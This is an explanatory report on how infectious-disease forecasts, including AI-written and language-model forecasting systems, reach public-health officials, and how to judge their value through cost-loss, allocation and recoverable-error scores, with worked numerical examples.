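# Using AI forecasts in public-health decisions: how predictions reach officials and whether they change what is done

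## How surveillance data become forecasts and reach officials

Infectious-disease forecasting estimates how much illness a population will have in the coming weeks or months, using data that health agencies already collect. It is best established for diseases that cause waves of hospital admissions, such as influenza and COVID-19. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of it. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's counterpart agency, opened a similar system for COVID-19 in March 2021. University groups supply most of the US influenza forecasts, and companies, health departments and a few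 individuals supply the rest. Their methods range from classical statistics to neural networks, and in 2025–26 some forecasts came from programs that an AI system had written. The forecasts are intended for officials, meaning the health-agency staff, ministers and other elected leaders who decide, for instance, whether hospitals should bring in extra staff.

### Surveillance, nowcast, forecast and scenario projection

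US hospitals must report to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a federal database, how many people they admit each week with laboratory-confirmed influenza. This is part of surveillance, the routine collection and analysis of health data to follow disease in a population. Surveillance data always describe the past. For example, on Wednesday 11 November 2026, the newest admissions figure was for the week that ended on Saturday 7 November.

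A nowcast is an estimate of the current situation that corrects for reports not yet received. If some hospitals have not sent in their counts, the raw total for last week is too low, and a nowcast estimates what the total will be once every hospital has reported.

A forecast states what is likely to happen, and with what uncertainty, given data up to now. *Disease Forecasting Tools Can Support Policymaking During Epidemics* (2024), from the US National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), compares it to a 30% chance of rain. On 11 November, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November. The lead time (the time from receiving a forecast to the event it predicts) was at most about two and a half weeks, yet the top of the range was about four times the bottom. An unusual season may partly explain the wide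 range. By mid-October the cumulative rate of flu hospitalisations was the highest for that point in any season since at least 2010–11, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How flu admissions compare to past seasons*.

A scenario projection estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held. In one result from RespiCompass, ECDC's tool for these projections, a 10% increase in vaccination coverage among people aged 65 and over was associated with an average 6% reduction in flu-like illness in older adults (Finnegan, 2025, *Disease forecasting*). This is not a forecast that coverage will rise. Projections are hard to check afterwards because the assumed conditions may never occur, but CDC checked some of its own in its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. In August 2025 it had projected COVID-19 hospitalisations with and without a new variant able to evade some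 existing immunity. The winter peak came within about a week of the projected date but was lower than projected.

### One week in a forecast hub

In a forecast hub, many teams submit forecasts in the same format so that the organisers can combine and score them. FluSight, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and ECDC's RespiCast all work in roughly this way, and all start from data that arrive late.

US hubs count weeks from Sunday to Saturday. According to the FluSight Forecast Hub's instructions, the admissions count for the week just ended arrives on Wednesday, the day forecasts are due. That count is preliminary because missing reports come in later and agencies reclassify some admissions, so the data behind a forecast can change after the team submits it. For the week ending 7 November 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data in 30 states and nationally, and CDC cautioned that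 low reporting could affect the validity of the forecasts.

A research consortium in New Zealand sent health officials weekly reports through the 2025 winter. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared the trends in those reports with trends estimated from the finished data. In late July, the reports showed COVID-19 cases falling faster than they were, largely because the latest counts were too low and the following week's data raised them. Correcting for this requires a record of how earlier counts grew after they were first published. The team could not make the correction because it had only the final data for past seasons.

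Teams in the US hubs have until 11 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday to submit forecasts, the common deadline that the RSV Forecast Hub set out in its plans. RSV, or respiratory syncytial virus, commonly causes winter infections of the lungs and airways. Teams submit each forecast as a set of quantiles instead of a single figure. A quantile is a value with a stated chance that the outcome will fall at or below it. If a team's 0.9 quantile for Ohio next week is 500 hospital admissions, the team puts the chance of 500 or fewer at 90%. The COVID-19 hub asks for 23 quantiles, which form a median and eleven ranges nested around it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts for 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three. A full submission therefore contains 4,784 numbers.

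According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, every model in the COVID-19 hub uses state-level hospital admissions, and some add other data, such as virus levels in wastewater. The models differ in how they turn these data into forecasts. *Defining Disease Forecasting and Modeling*, a guide from the US Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), distinguishes mechanistic models, which simulate how infection passes between people, from statistical models, which extend patterns in past data.

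The organisers then combine the forecasts of several models into a single forecast, called an ensemble. In RespiCast, ECDC takes the median of the submitted values at each quantile. Suppose five models put their 0.975 quantile at 20,000, 24,000, 30,000, 34,000 and 90,000 admissions. The median is 30,000, but the mean is 39,600 because one extreme value pulls it up. The European COVID-19 hub began with the mean and later switched to the median, according to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*.

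The case for combining models is mostly empirical. Hines and colleagues found the FluSight ensemble among the top forecasts in every season they analysed, while no single type of model was consistently best. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis and colleagues (2024) report that the ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the second by the weighted interval score, a standard measure of how close and how well calibrated a forecast's ranges are. Picking a single model in advance was much riskier, because only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

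European results are similar. Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, scored two winters of forecasts for 26 countries. The ensemble beat both the individual models and a baseline that carries the last observed value forward in most countries and weeks. But its ranges tended to be too narrow, particularly in some countries, so officials there can expect the true value to fall outside a "95%" range more than one week in twenty. CDC also warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend, which is when forecasts would be most useful to officials.

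The last step is review and publication. In the original US COVID-19 hub, which stopped taking submissions in May 2024, researchers assembled the ensemble on Tuesday, CDC staff checked it, and CDC published it on Thursday, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. CDC last updated the page with the FluSight forecast of 11 November 2026 on Friday 13 November, when the newest data were six days old. Counts for past weeks can still change after a forecast is published. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put admissions for the week ending 24 October at about 3,600 (range 2,500 to 5,800), down from the 3,800 "so far reported" for the week ending 10 October, a figure that late reports could still change.

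### From a published forecast to a briefing

Forecasts often reach officials through regular situation reports. One from ACCIDDA, a US centre for outbreak analytics, shows the latest hub ensemble forecasts beside each state's hospital admissions for the current and previous seasons.

RespiCast, which ECDC launched in November 2023, serves many national agencies at once. Its forecasts cover the next one to four weeks, and ECDC uses them itself and passes them to public-health professionals. Finnegan reports that participation grew from seven teams with 15 models in 2023–24 to ten teams with 25 models by January 2025. Because surveillance systems differ between countries, the numbers are not directly comparable, and ECDC recommends looking at trends instead of absolute values. Two of RespiCast's main measures, influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection, count primary-care patients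 with certain symptoms, so a hospital planner cannot read the number of beds needed directly from them.

New Zealand's system is smaller and closer to its users. Between 6 June and 3 October 2025, the consortium sent 15 reports to the Ministry of Health and Health New Zealand. Each gave current trends and the probability that cases or admissions were growing, and the later ones also included 28-day forecasts. These forecasts first appeared in the sixth report, on 1 August, because the team had been developing and testing them until then. Influenza had already peaked in late June and RSV in early July. The sixth report's influenza data ended on 19 July, so its forecast ran to 16 August and gave officials 15 days of lead time rather than 28.

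Plank and colleagues found that 99.6% of the influenza observations fell inside the 95% ranges, which means the ranges were wider than they needed to be. This is probably partly due to small numbers, as the influenza data came from four hospitals in the Auckland area, whose region holds about 23% of the population. The forecasts came from one model, and the team plans to move to an ensemble.

The California Department of Public Health has its own modellers. It was among the 36 groups whose 46 forecasts went into the FluSight ensemble of 11 November 2026, so it contributes to the national forecast as well as receiving it. The department also runs CalCAT, a public website dating from 2020 that shows nowcasts, forecasts and scenario projections for the state, its regions and its counties. The county figures matter because strain on hospitals is local and FluSight doesn't forecast below the state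 level.

### Where AI enters

Most AI in this field is used like any other forecasting model. A machine-learning forecaster takes in past counts and produces the same set of quantiles as its competitors. RespiCast's contributors include a neural network trained on ten years of Italian data on flu-like illness, and Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model that its team runs without any training on the disease in question. Influpaint adapts a method from image generation. It fills in the remaining weeks of a season to fit the weeks already observed, much as photo software fills in a missing patch. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that, in real-time FluSight submissions for 2024–25, Influpaint ranked first of 36 models on the absolute weighted interval score and eleventh on the relative version, so its rank depended on the scoring rule.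 Machine learning as a class has no clear advantage. Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better in the seasons up to 2019–20, when the target was flu-like illness, and that no type was consistently ahead after the target became hospital admissions.

PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins University, uses a language model to predict disease trends and hospitalisations. Language models are attractive for this because they can take in information that isn't a neat series of numbers. BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* explains that the system converts several types of data into a form a language model can process, and that earlier models had struggled when new variants and policies appeared. HospiMedica's *New AI Tool Accurately Predicts Spread of Infectious Disease* reports that PandemicLLM significantly outperformed existing methods, but the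 comparison was retrospective, using past COVID-19 data.

Google's system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), writes the forecasting software. It takes a description of the task, past data, a score to improve and, optionally, summaries of research papers. A language model writes a program, which the system runs and scores. A search procedure then chooses which programs to rewrite next, returning to an earlier version when a line of changes stops helping. The resulting program produces the hub's quantiles. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season after the fact. Its average weighted interval score (lower is better) was 26, about 11% better than the US hub ensemble's 29.

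Almost none of that improvement was real. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, pointed out that ERA had worked from the corrected data available at the end of the season, while the hub's teams had worked from whatever had arrived by each deadline. They sorted the forecasts by how much the last data point later changed:

| Later change in the last data point | ERA's score relative to the ensemble's |
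|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 (equal) |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 (31% better) |

Where corrections hardly changed the data, the two performed equally well. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the ensemble is still a good result for machine-written software. But the same flaw can affect any retrospective test that uses corrected data, and they note that many such studies treat it as a minor limitation.

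Google then entered the hubs live, which removes the problem because forecasts cannot use data that do not exist yet. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of several machine-written models that consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025–26 season. Google Research (2026) reported in April that it stood at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19; for RSV, which had no public leaderboard, it relied on its own analysis. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and an author of the paper. His involvement is less worrying because CDC keeps the FluSight submissions in an open repository where others can rescore them, and because Bracher and Funk, who criticized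 the earlier test, call the live performance convincing.

In live use over one season, an AI system has forecast three diseases as well as the best combined forecasts from expert teams. It is too early in the 2026–27 season for accuracy scores, and Google is not on CDC's list of teams contributing to the FluSight ensemble of 11 November 2026.

Other tools look for outbreaks instead of predicting counts. Systems such as HealthMap scan news reports and official notices and issue alerts naming a disease and a place, which a human analyst then checks. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) predict the timing of outbreaks by combining Google search trends, another early signal, with conventional surveillance, which they estimate lags events by one to two weeks. *EpiGuard* (2026) automates more of the analyst's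 job by using a language model to assess the evidence, draw on a pool of forecasting models and write a structured report. In a retrospective case study, it detected the rise of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice. A single outbreak chosen after the event doesn't show how often such a system would raise false alarms.

### The chain from prediction to outcome

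The accuracy results above cover only the predictions, and even an accurate prediction helps nobody until someone acts on it. NCSL's brief reproduces a British government diagram that runs from data through information and intelligence to decisions. Judging whether forecasting does any good also requires knowing what happens after the decision. The table below traces this longer path for influenza. The forecast is CDC's and the rest of the example is invented, although CDC does name extra staffing and delayed elective surgery as possible responses to a surge in COVID-19 admissions.

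| Link | Influenza example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The FluSight ensemble gives 8,300 to 34,400 US admissions for the week ending 28 November, with a similar range for each state | Incomplete reporting or a sudden change in trend puts the true number outside the range |
| Briefing | A state epidemiologist explains the state's range to the health secretary | The secretary hears only the middle figure |
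| Decision | The secretary asks hospitals to prepare for the upper end | The secretary had already decided, and the forecast made no difference |
| Action | Hospitals bring in temporary nurses and postpone elective surgery | No nurses are available at such short notice |
| Outcome | Fewer patients wait for a bed | Admissions stay low, and the postponed operations were a cost without a benefit |

Each step also reduces lead time. CDC had posted its page by Friday 13 November. If the briefing happens on Monday 16 November and hospitals need ten days to bring in nurses, the nurses start on Thursday 26 November, with two days of the forecast week left.

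## Matching a forecast to a decision and judging its worth

In the influenza example above, the temporary nurses start work with two days of the forecast week left. The health secretary needs a forecast that looks further ahead or an action that takes less than ten days, because a more accurate forecast would not fix the timing. Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the decision, and the same forecast can save one official money and cost another more than having no forecast.

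### Settling the decision first

Before comparing models, whoever runs the system should write down what the official can decide, which options are available, and the last day each option would still work. Existing plans often leave this out. Shearer, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response* that national pandemic policies cover many control measures but often make only nonspecific recommendations. CDC gives more concrete examples, saying that forecasts of hospital admissions have supported decisions about staffing, elective surgery, and buying consumables and equipment.

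Some actions need more warning than others. Suppose a hospital group needs two days to postpone operations, ten days to bring in nurses and six weeks to buy ventilators, and its managers take three days to make a decision. A forecast made 14 days ahead leaves them 11 days to act. That is enough time to postpone operations or bring in nurses, but not to buy ventilators, however accurate the forecast is.

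Bilinski (2025), in *Sunny with a Chance of Hurricane*, a talk on judging epidemic forecasts, notes that the notice people get before a hurricane evacuation already depends on the storm's category, with 24 to 48 hours for categories 1 to 3 and 72 hours for categories 4 and 5.

The choice of what to forecast also affects lead time. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* points out that infections usually show up in case reports sooner than in death reports, which makes case forecasts potentially more useful for guiding action. But a hospital manager needs to know how many patients to expect, and the share of cases that end up in hospital can change with a new variant or a change in testing.

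### Forecasts and the effects of acting

An official who sees a forecast of rising admissions will usually ask what would happen if schools closed or more people got vaccinated. Even a very accurate forecast doesn't answer that question. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, describe forecasts as conditional extrapolations, which extend observed trends under the assumptions built into the model and its data. To predict the result of a new intervention, a model also needs assumptions about how the intervention would change transmission, behaviour and the surveillance data. Those assumptions are often unstated and sometimes missing from the model.

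Suppose governors close schools only when hospital admissions are climbing steeply. In past data, closures will then tend to come just before weeks of high admissions. A statistical model can use this pattern to forecast next week's admissions well. But anyone who read the pattern as the effect of closing schools would wrongly conclude that closures raise admissions.

The data can also mislead when people misreport what they do. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% were not wearing them. A model based on the survey answers would classify most of these people as mask wearers and would probably underestimate how well masks work.

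Officials often hear about the projected effects of interventions, which a plain forecast does not contain. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, a global study, reports which measures respondents said modellers communicated for decisions. The projected impact of interventions was the most common, at 65% (80 of 123 respondents), just ahead of the epidemic peak at 64%. Estimating that impact requires scenario projections with and without the intervention, or a study of what the intervention did elsewhere.

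Some teams avoid the confusion by publishing only forecasts. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that decided from the start not to publish longer-term scenarios, partly because the difference between a forecast and a what-if experiment is hard to explain to policymakers. However, publishing only forecasts leaves officials without any estimate of what their options would achieve.

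The information an official needs depends partly on whether the planned action changes the number of people who fall ill or only prepares for them. A bed planner mostly needs a plain forecast of admissions, because extra beds do not change how many people catch influenza. A vaccination campaign does, so its planner also needs an estimate of the campaign's effect.

Actions that change the outcome create a second problem, because a forecast that prompts them can then look wrong. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes the best-known case. In 2020 Imperial College projected that millions would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. The United States and the United Kingdom took significant national action only after that. The epidemic then moved away from the worst case, and the projection no longer matched events. This does not show that the projection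 was mistaken, since it applied only if there was no distancing.

Kucharski, in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, compares this to poker. A player who folds because calling a bet would probably lose a lot of money doesn't complain afterwards that the loss never came. Kucharski contributed about forty reports to a British advisory group on COVID-19 and says that hardly any of them involved a forecast. He also warns against the opposite error of assuming that people will never let an epidemic get out of hand. A model built on that assumption cannot show a bad outcome, so officials lose the warning that might have made them act.

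Forecasters could excuse almost any false alarm by saying that people acted on the warning and prevented the outcome. That claim is credible only if the record shows that people acted after the forecast, early enough and on a large enough scale to explain the difference between the forecast and what happened. Stating a prediction's conditions also helps, because anyone can check the prediction if those conditions hold. In early May 2021, for example, Kucharski's team predicted that the Delta variant would make up most sequenced UK cases by mid-May if it was as transmissible as they estimated and reopening went ahead as planned.

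How much of a problem this is depends on the disease. Kucharski notes that seasonal infections such as influenza generally don't trigger large policy responses during an outbreak, with exceptions such as school closures in Hong Kong. Scoring most influenza forecasts against what happened is therefore reasonable, but the same comparison can be badly misleading in a pandemic.

### The weighted interval score

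Forecast hubs mostly rank their models by the weighted interval score. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, set out the standard formula, which starts with a score for a single range. Call the bottom of the range l, the top u and the observed value y. Let α be the chance that the forecast leaves for values outside the range, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% range. Then:

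Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (shortfall of y below l, if any) + (2/α) × (excess of y above u, if any)

The width of the range always counts against the forecast, and a miss adds a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. The penalty is heavier for ranges that should rarely miss. The full score combines K ranges with the error of the median, m:

Weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

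In the COVID-19 hub, K is 11, but one range is enough to show how the score works. Suppose a forecast has a median of 500 admissions and an 80% range of 400 to 650.

- If 600 people are admitted, the interval score is just the width, 250. The weighted interval score is (½ × 100 + 0.1 × 250) ÷ 1.5 = 50.
- If 700 people are admitted, the range misses by 50, so the interval score is 250 + 10 × 50 = 750. The weighted interval score is (½ × 200 + 0.1 × 750) ÷ 1.5, or about 117.
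- If 600 people are admitted but the range had run from 200 to 1,000, the weighted interval score is about 87. The wide range was right, but it was also less informative.

The score is useful for running a hub because it is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by submitting what they really believe.

It is less useful for helping an official choose a model. The score is in the units of the data, here admissions, so large states and surge weeks dominate an average. It also ignores the direction of an error. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) proved that, for bell-shaped distributions, two models get the same expected score if one forecasts too high and the other too low by the same amount, with ranges of the same width. These errors have different consequences for a hospital, which could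 have 100 spare beds in one case and be 100 beds short in the other.

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that researchers chose the weights in the weighted interval score to approximate an existing statistical score, without a particular public-health decision in mind. The score is still linked to decisions. Suppose that each extra hospital bed costs C and each missing bed causes a loss of L. An official planning for one hospital should add beds until the chance of needing one more falls to C/L. If C/L is 0.1, the right number of beds is the forecast's 0.9 quantile, and only that quantile matters to this official. The weighted interval score in effect averages over officials with many different ratios, so a model with an excellent median but a poor upper tail can score well overall and still leave this hospital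 short of beds.

### When acting pays

Many decisions come down to acting or not acting. Gerlee and colleagues take their framework for these from meteorology. Acting costs C whether or not the surge comes. Not acting costs nothing if there is no surge and L if there is one. If the probability of a surge is p, an official who doesn't act should expect to lose p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, which is the same as saying:

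Act when p is greater than C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. If preparing costs $200,000 and an unprepared surge would cost $1 million, the ratio is 0.2, so the official should prepare whenever the chance of a surge is above 20%. At 25%, preparing is worthwhile even though the surge probably won't happen, because four preparations cost $800,000 and on average prevent one $1 million loss.

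The simple version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If extra staff would prevent only half of the $1 million, L falls to $500,000 and the threshold doubles to 40%. To use even a plain forecast, an official therefore needs to know what the action would achieve, which the forecast does not provide.

Bilinski uses a more general version in which a needless action can cost a different amount from a needed one. The rule is then to act when p/(1 − p) is greater than the cost of a needless action divided by the net benefit of a needed one. With the figures above, the cost divided by the net benefit is $200,000/$800,000, or 0.25, so the threshold for p is again 20%.

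Under this rule, the cost of a forecast error can also depend on its direction. Suppose the true chance of a surge, p, is 30% and the threshold is 20%. If a model overestimates the chance at 45%, the official prepares and spends $200,000. If it underestimates the chance at 15%, the official waits and should expect to lose $300,000. Gerlee and colleagues show that when two such models lead to different actions, following the higher one costs L × (C/L − p) more on average than following the lower one. In this example the difference is −$100,000, so following the higher model saves $100,000 on average. If the true chance were 10%, following the higher model would cost $100,000 more on average.

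All of this assumes that the stated probability is accurate. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill (2025)*, a study of weather-dependent decisions, adds a check on whether the costs a user would expect from a forecast match those the user then incurs. The same check is worth making in public health. The RespiCast ensemble's ranges, for example, were too narrow and gave extreme values too little probability. An official with a low threshold for acting could see such a forecast and wait when the rule, applied to the true probability, would have favoured acting.

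### A worked example

Suppose a surge occurs in 10% of weeks and costs a hospital group $1 million if the group is unprepared. A forecast raises an alarm before 80% of surges and in 10% of the other weeks. Over 100 weeks with 10 surges, the group gets 8 correct alarms and 9 false alarms, and the forecast misses 2 surges.

If preparing costs $200,000, following the forecast means preparing 17 times, for $3.4 million, and losing $2 million in the two missed surges. The total is $5.4 million, or an average of $54,000 a week. Never acting would cost an average of $100,000 a week and always acting $200,000, so never acting is the better fixed policy. With perfect foresight, officials would prepare only for the 10 surges, at an average of $20,000 a week.

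The forecast's value is the saving over the best fixed policy, divided by the saving that a perfect forecast would give:

Value = (100,000 − 54,000) ÷ (100,000 − 20,000) = 0.575

A value of 1 means the forecast is as useful as perfect foresight, and 0 means it adds nothing to the fixed policy. A negative value means following the forecast is worse than ignoring it.

If preparing costs $600,000 instead, following the same forecast costs $122,000 a week, while never acting still costs $100,000 and perfect foresight costs $60,000. The forecast's value is then −0.55, so officials would do better to ignore its alarms, even though it is exactly as accurate as before.

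The table gives the average weekly expense for a range of ratios, with L fixed at $1 million.

| C/L | Best fixed policy | Following the forecast | Perfect foresight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $20,000 (always act) | $23,400 | $2,000 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | $50,000 (always act) | $28,500 | $5,000 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | $100,000 (either) | $37,000 | $10,000 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | $100,000 (never act) | $54,000 | $20,000 | 0.575 |
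| 0.40 | $100,000 (never act) | $88,000 | $40,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | $100,000 (never act) | $122,000 | $60,000 | −0.55 |

The forecast is useful only when C/L is between 0.024 and 0.47. Of the 17 alarms, 8 precede a surge, so the chance of a surge after an alarm is 47%. If C/L is above 0.47, even an alarm does not justify preparing. Of the 83 weeks without an alarm, 2 have a surge, or 2.4%. If C/L is below 0.024, preparing is worthwhile every week, with or without an alarm.

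The forecast's value is highest when C/L equals the frequency of surges, because history alone gives the least guidance there. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting (2026)* found the same peak in tests of an AI weather model. Percentage accuracy does not measure this value. The forecast in the example is right in 89 weeks out of 100, while predicting "no surge" every week would be right in 90.

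Publishing a probability instead of an alarm can widen the range of ratios for which a forecast is useful. An official who faces a ratio of 0.6 could act only in the weeks when the probability exceeds 60%, if there are any. In the weather tests, one-day-ahead forecasts of unusually warm conditions had positive value for ratios of about 0.06 to 0.56 when they gave a single outcome, and from 0.01 to 0.71 when an ensemble gave probabilities.

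However, published figures can overstate a forecast's value. *MW-Nowcast (2026)*, which evaluates six-hour rainfall forecasts, tries all the available probability thresholds at each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. An official has to choose a threshold before knowing the results and may get less value, especially if the forecast's probabilities are too high or too low.

### Value scores for influenza and COVID-19 forecasts

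Gerlee and colleagues applied the cost-loss method to past FluSight forecasts. They imagined an official who decides once, at the start of the season, whether to prepare for a severe one by promoting vaccination and expanding the capacity to vaccinate. A season counted as severe if flu-like illness peaked above 6.6% of outpatient visits. They compared an official who used the forecasts with one who relied on the historical probability of a severe season, 32%.

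Five of the six component models had positive value at some cost-loss ratio. Ranking the models by value gave a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. CU-BMA had the highest average value, 0.47, although it came second to last on CDC's accuracy score. The most accurate models had slightly negative average values. The model that ranked second on value used only data from past seasons and was the least accurate of the group.

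These results are based on seven seasons, and only one, 2017–18, was severe. That year CU-BMA put the chance of a severe season at 54.5%. For an official with a ratio of 0.5, this was just enough to justify preparing, and the model got a perfect value of 1. If it had given 49%, the official would not have prepared, and the value would have been 0.

The penalties are just as sensitive at low ratios. At a ratio of 0.05, preparing in all seven seasons would cost 35% of the loss from one severe season, so a model that led the official never to prepare would score about −2.2 because it missed the one severe season. The method is sound, but one severe season is far too little evidence for choosing between models.

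A larger test found much better agreement between accuracy and value. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast*, a master's thesis that Gerlee supervised, Blomster (2026) used weekly FluSight forecasts of whether flu-like illness in the United States as a whole would rise by at least a given percentage, from 0 to 50%, over the next one to four weeks. Blomster ranked nine models on three accuracy measures and on value, across cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The rankings mostly agreed. The ensemble and the ReichLab-KCDE models did well on both accuracy and value, while CU-BMA did badly on both.

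For weekly decisions, an accurate model is probably a good first choice, and the reversal in the seasonal study may be largely due to chance. However, nine models from one surveillance system are a small sample, and the agreement between accuracy and value was imperfect. One model, CU-EAKFC-SIRS, did relatively better on value than on accuracy.

Blomster also found that forecasts for later weeks tended to add more value, even though they were less accurate. One possible reason is that more can change in four weeks than in one, which leaves more for a forecast to add. Another is that the historical baseline gets worse. An official who needs three weeks to act should therefore not dismiss a three-week forecast merely because the one-week forecast is more accurate.

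*From metric to action* (Mills, Irons and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that translates COVID-19 forecasts into quantities that matter to public health and scores them by their value for particular decision-makers and epidemic events. In forecasts of weekly cases, ensembles often provided the most value, but not for every decision-maker, event, place and time. This supports using an ensemble by default while checking that it suits the decision at hand.

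Bilinski asked a simpler question: when a COVID-19 forecast signals a change, how often is it right? The analysis covered US hub forecasts of cases and hospitalisations from August 2020 to June 2022. It turned each forecast into a yes-or-no prediction, for example that cases would exceed 20 per 100,000 people and be higher than on the day of the forecast. The predictions were right about 60–80% of the time. In preliminary results, Bilinski derived some rules of thumb:

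- Act on a signal of an increase if one false alarm for every two to four correct calls is acceptable.
- Act on a signal of a decrease only if a 50–50 chance of being right is acceptable.
- Stay put on a signal of no change, which was right about 75–95% of the time.

Responding to a forecast increase is worthwhile if the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is below roughly 0.67 to 0.8, which is true of many inexpensive preparations. Sending surge staff home because a forecast shows a decline is much riskier. The analysis reduced each forecast to a yes or no based on its average, which discards most of the information about uncertainty. An official with a low ratio would want to act well before the average crossed the threshold.

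### Sharing scarce beds among regions

Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score for officials who must divide a fixed supply among regions. They start from a forecast of need in each region and divide the supply so that the forecast chance of running short is as equal as possible everywhere. After the event, they count the need that went unmet and subtract whatever would have gone unmet even with perfect foresight. The remainder is the allocation score, so 0 is best.

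In one example, there are 10 units to share between two regions, and the forecast leads to 2 going to the first and 8 to the second. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so the first region has one unused unit and the second is two units short. One unit of unmet need was unavoidable because total need was 11 and supply was 10, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

A forecast that doubled the predicted need in both regions would produce the same allocation and the same score, because only the proportions matter. The weighted interval score, by contrast, penalises a forecast for being too high or too low in each region separately.

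The team then scored US hub forecasts from the first Omicron wave of COVID-19, in the winter of 2021–22. They imagined dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the states two weeks ahead, with each new hospital admission needing one unit. They also scored two simple rules, one that divides the supply by population and one that uses a baseline carrying the latest admissions forward. The table shows averages over 13 weeks for selected methods, and lower is better in both columns.

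| Method | Allocation score (avoidable unmet need) | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Latest admissions carried forward | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The two scores broadly agreed about which models were good, but no individual model did better than dividing the supply in proportion to population, which needs no forecast. The hub ensemble did better than that by an average of 75 units, or 0.5% of the supply. That average includes weeks when supplies were plentiful and the allocation hardly mattered. Even so, Gerding and colleagues caution that such differences may be small compared with the imprecision in carrying out any allocation plan.

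The two scores ranked the models more differently in individual weeks. For 3 January 2022, around the national peak, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best weighted interval score and the third-worst allocation score. Allocating by its forecast would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts tended to be too low, but they were closer to the right proportions between states, and the model had the best allocation score.

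This was a hypothetical exercise. Not every patient needs the same equipment, and the score treats a unit of unmet need as equally bad everywhere, with no allowance for fairness or for more vulnerable populations. It also leaves out resources such as vaccines, which change how many people fall ill. The teams did not know their forecasts would be scored this way, and might have worked harder to get the proportions right if they had.

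### Errors a hospital can absorb

Marshall and colleagues instead score a forecast against the largest error that a user can recover from, which they call δ. For a single-number forecast, the score is the error divided by δ, up to a maximum of 1. A hospital that can add or remove 4 beds a day can correct an error of 28 beds over a week, so δ is 28. A forecast that is off by 14 beds scores 0.5, and one that is off by 28 or more scores 1, meaning it is useless. Errors of 30 and 60 beds get the same score because the hospital can't recover from either. The full version of the score applies the same idea to forecast ranges.

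The score was first tried on forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy for 42 hospitals in Maryland. At the hospital shown in detail, the 14-day forecasts had wider ranges than the 2-day forecasts but generally scored better, because the hospital would have had more time to correct a mistake. The model was a demonstration, and it may have benefited from corrected data that nobody had at the time.

The second test used the hub ensemble's real four-week-ahead forecasts of state hospitalisations from May 2021 to May 2022. Marshall and colleagues based each state's δ on past changes in its bed capacity. The forecasts became much less useful during surges and declines, and their usefulness varied more over time than between states. This fits CDC's warning about rapid changes in trend, and it means that a good average score can come mostly from quiet weeks when officials had little to decide.

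The result depends heavily on δ. A state that could expand its wards faster would have found more of the same forecasts useful. The score is also not a proper scoring rule, so if a hub used it to rank forecasters, they could improve their scores by submitting forecasts that differ from what they believe. Marshall and colleagues recommend using it only to evaluate past forecasts.

### When costs and losses are unknown or disputed

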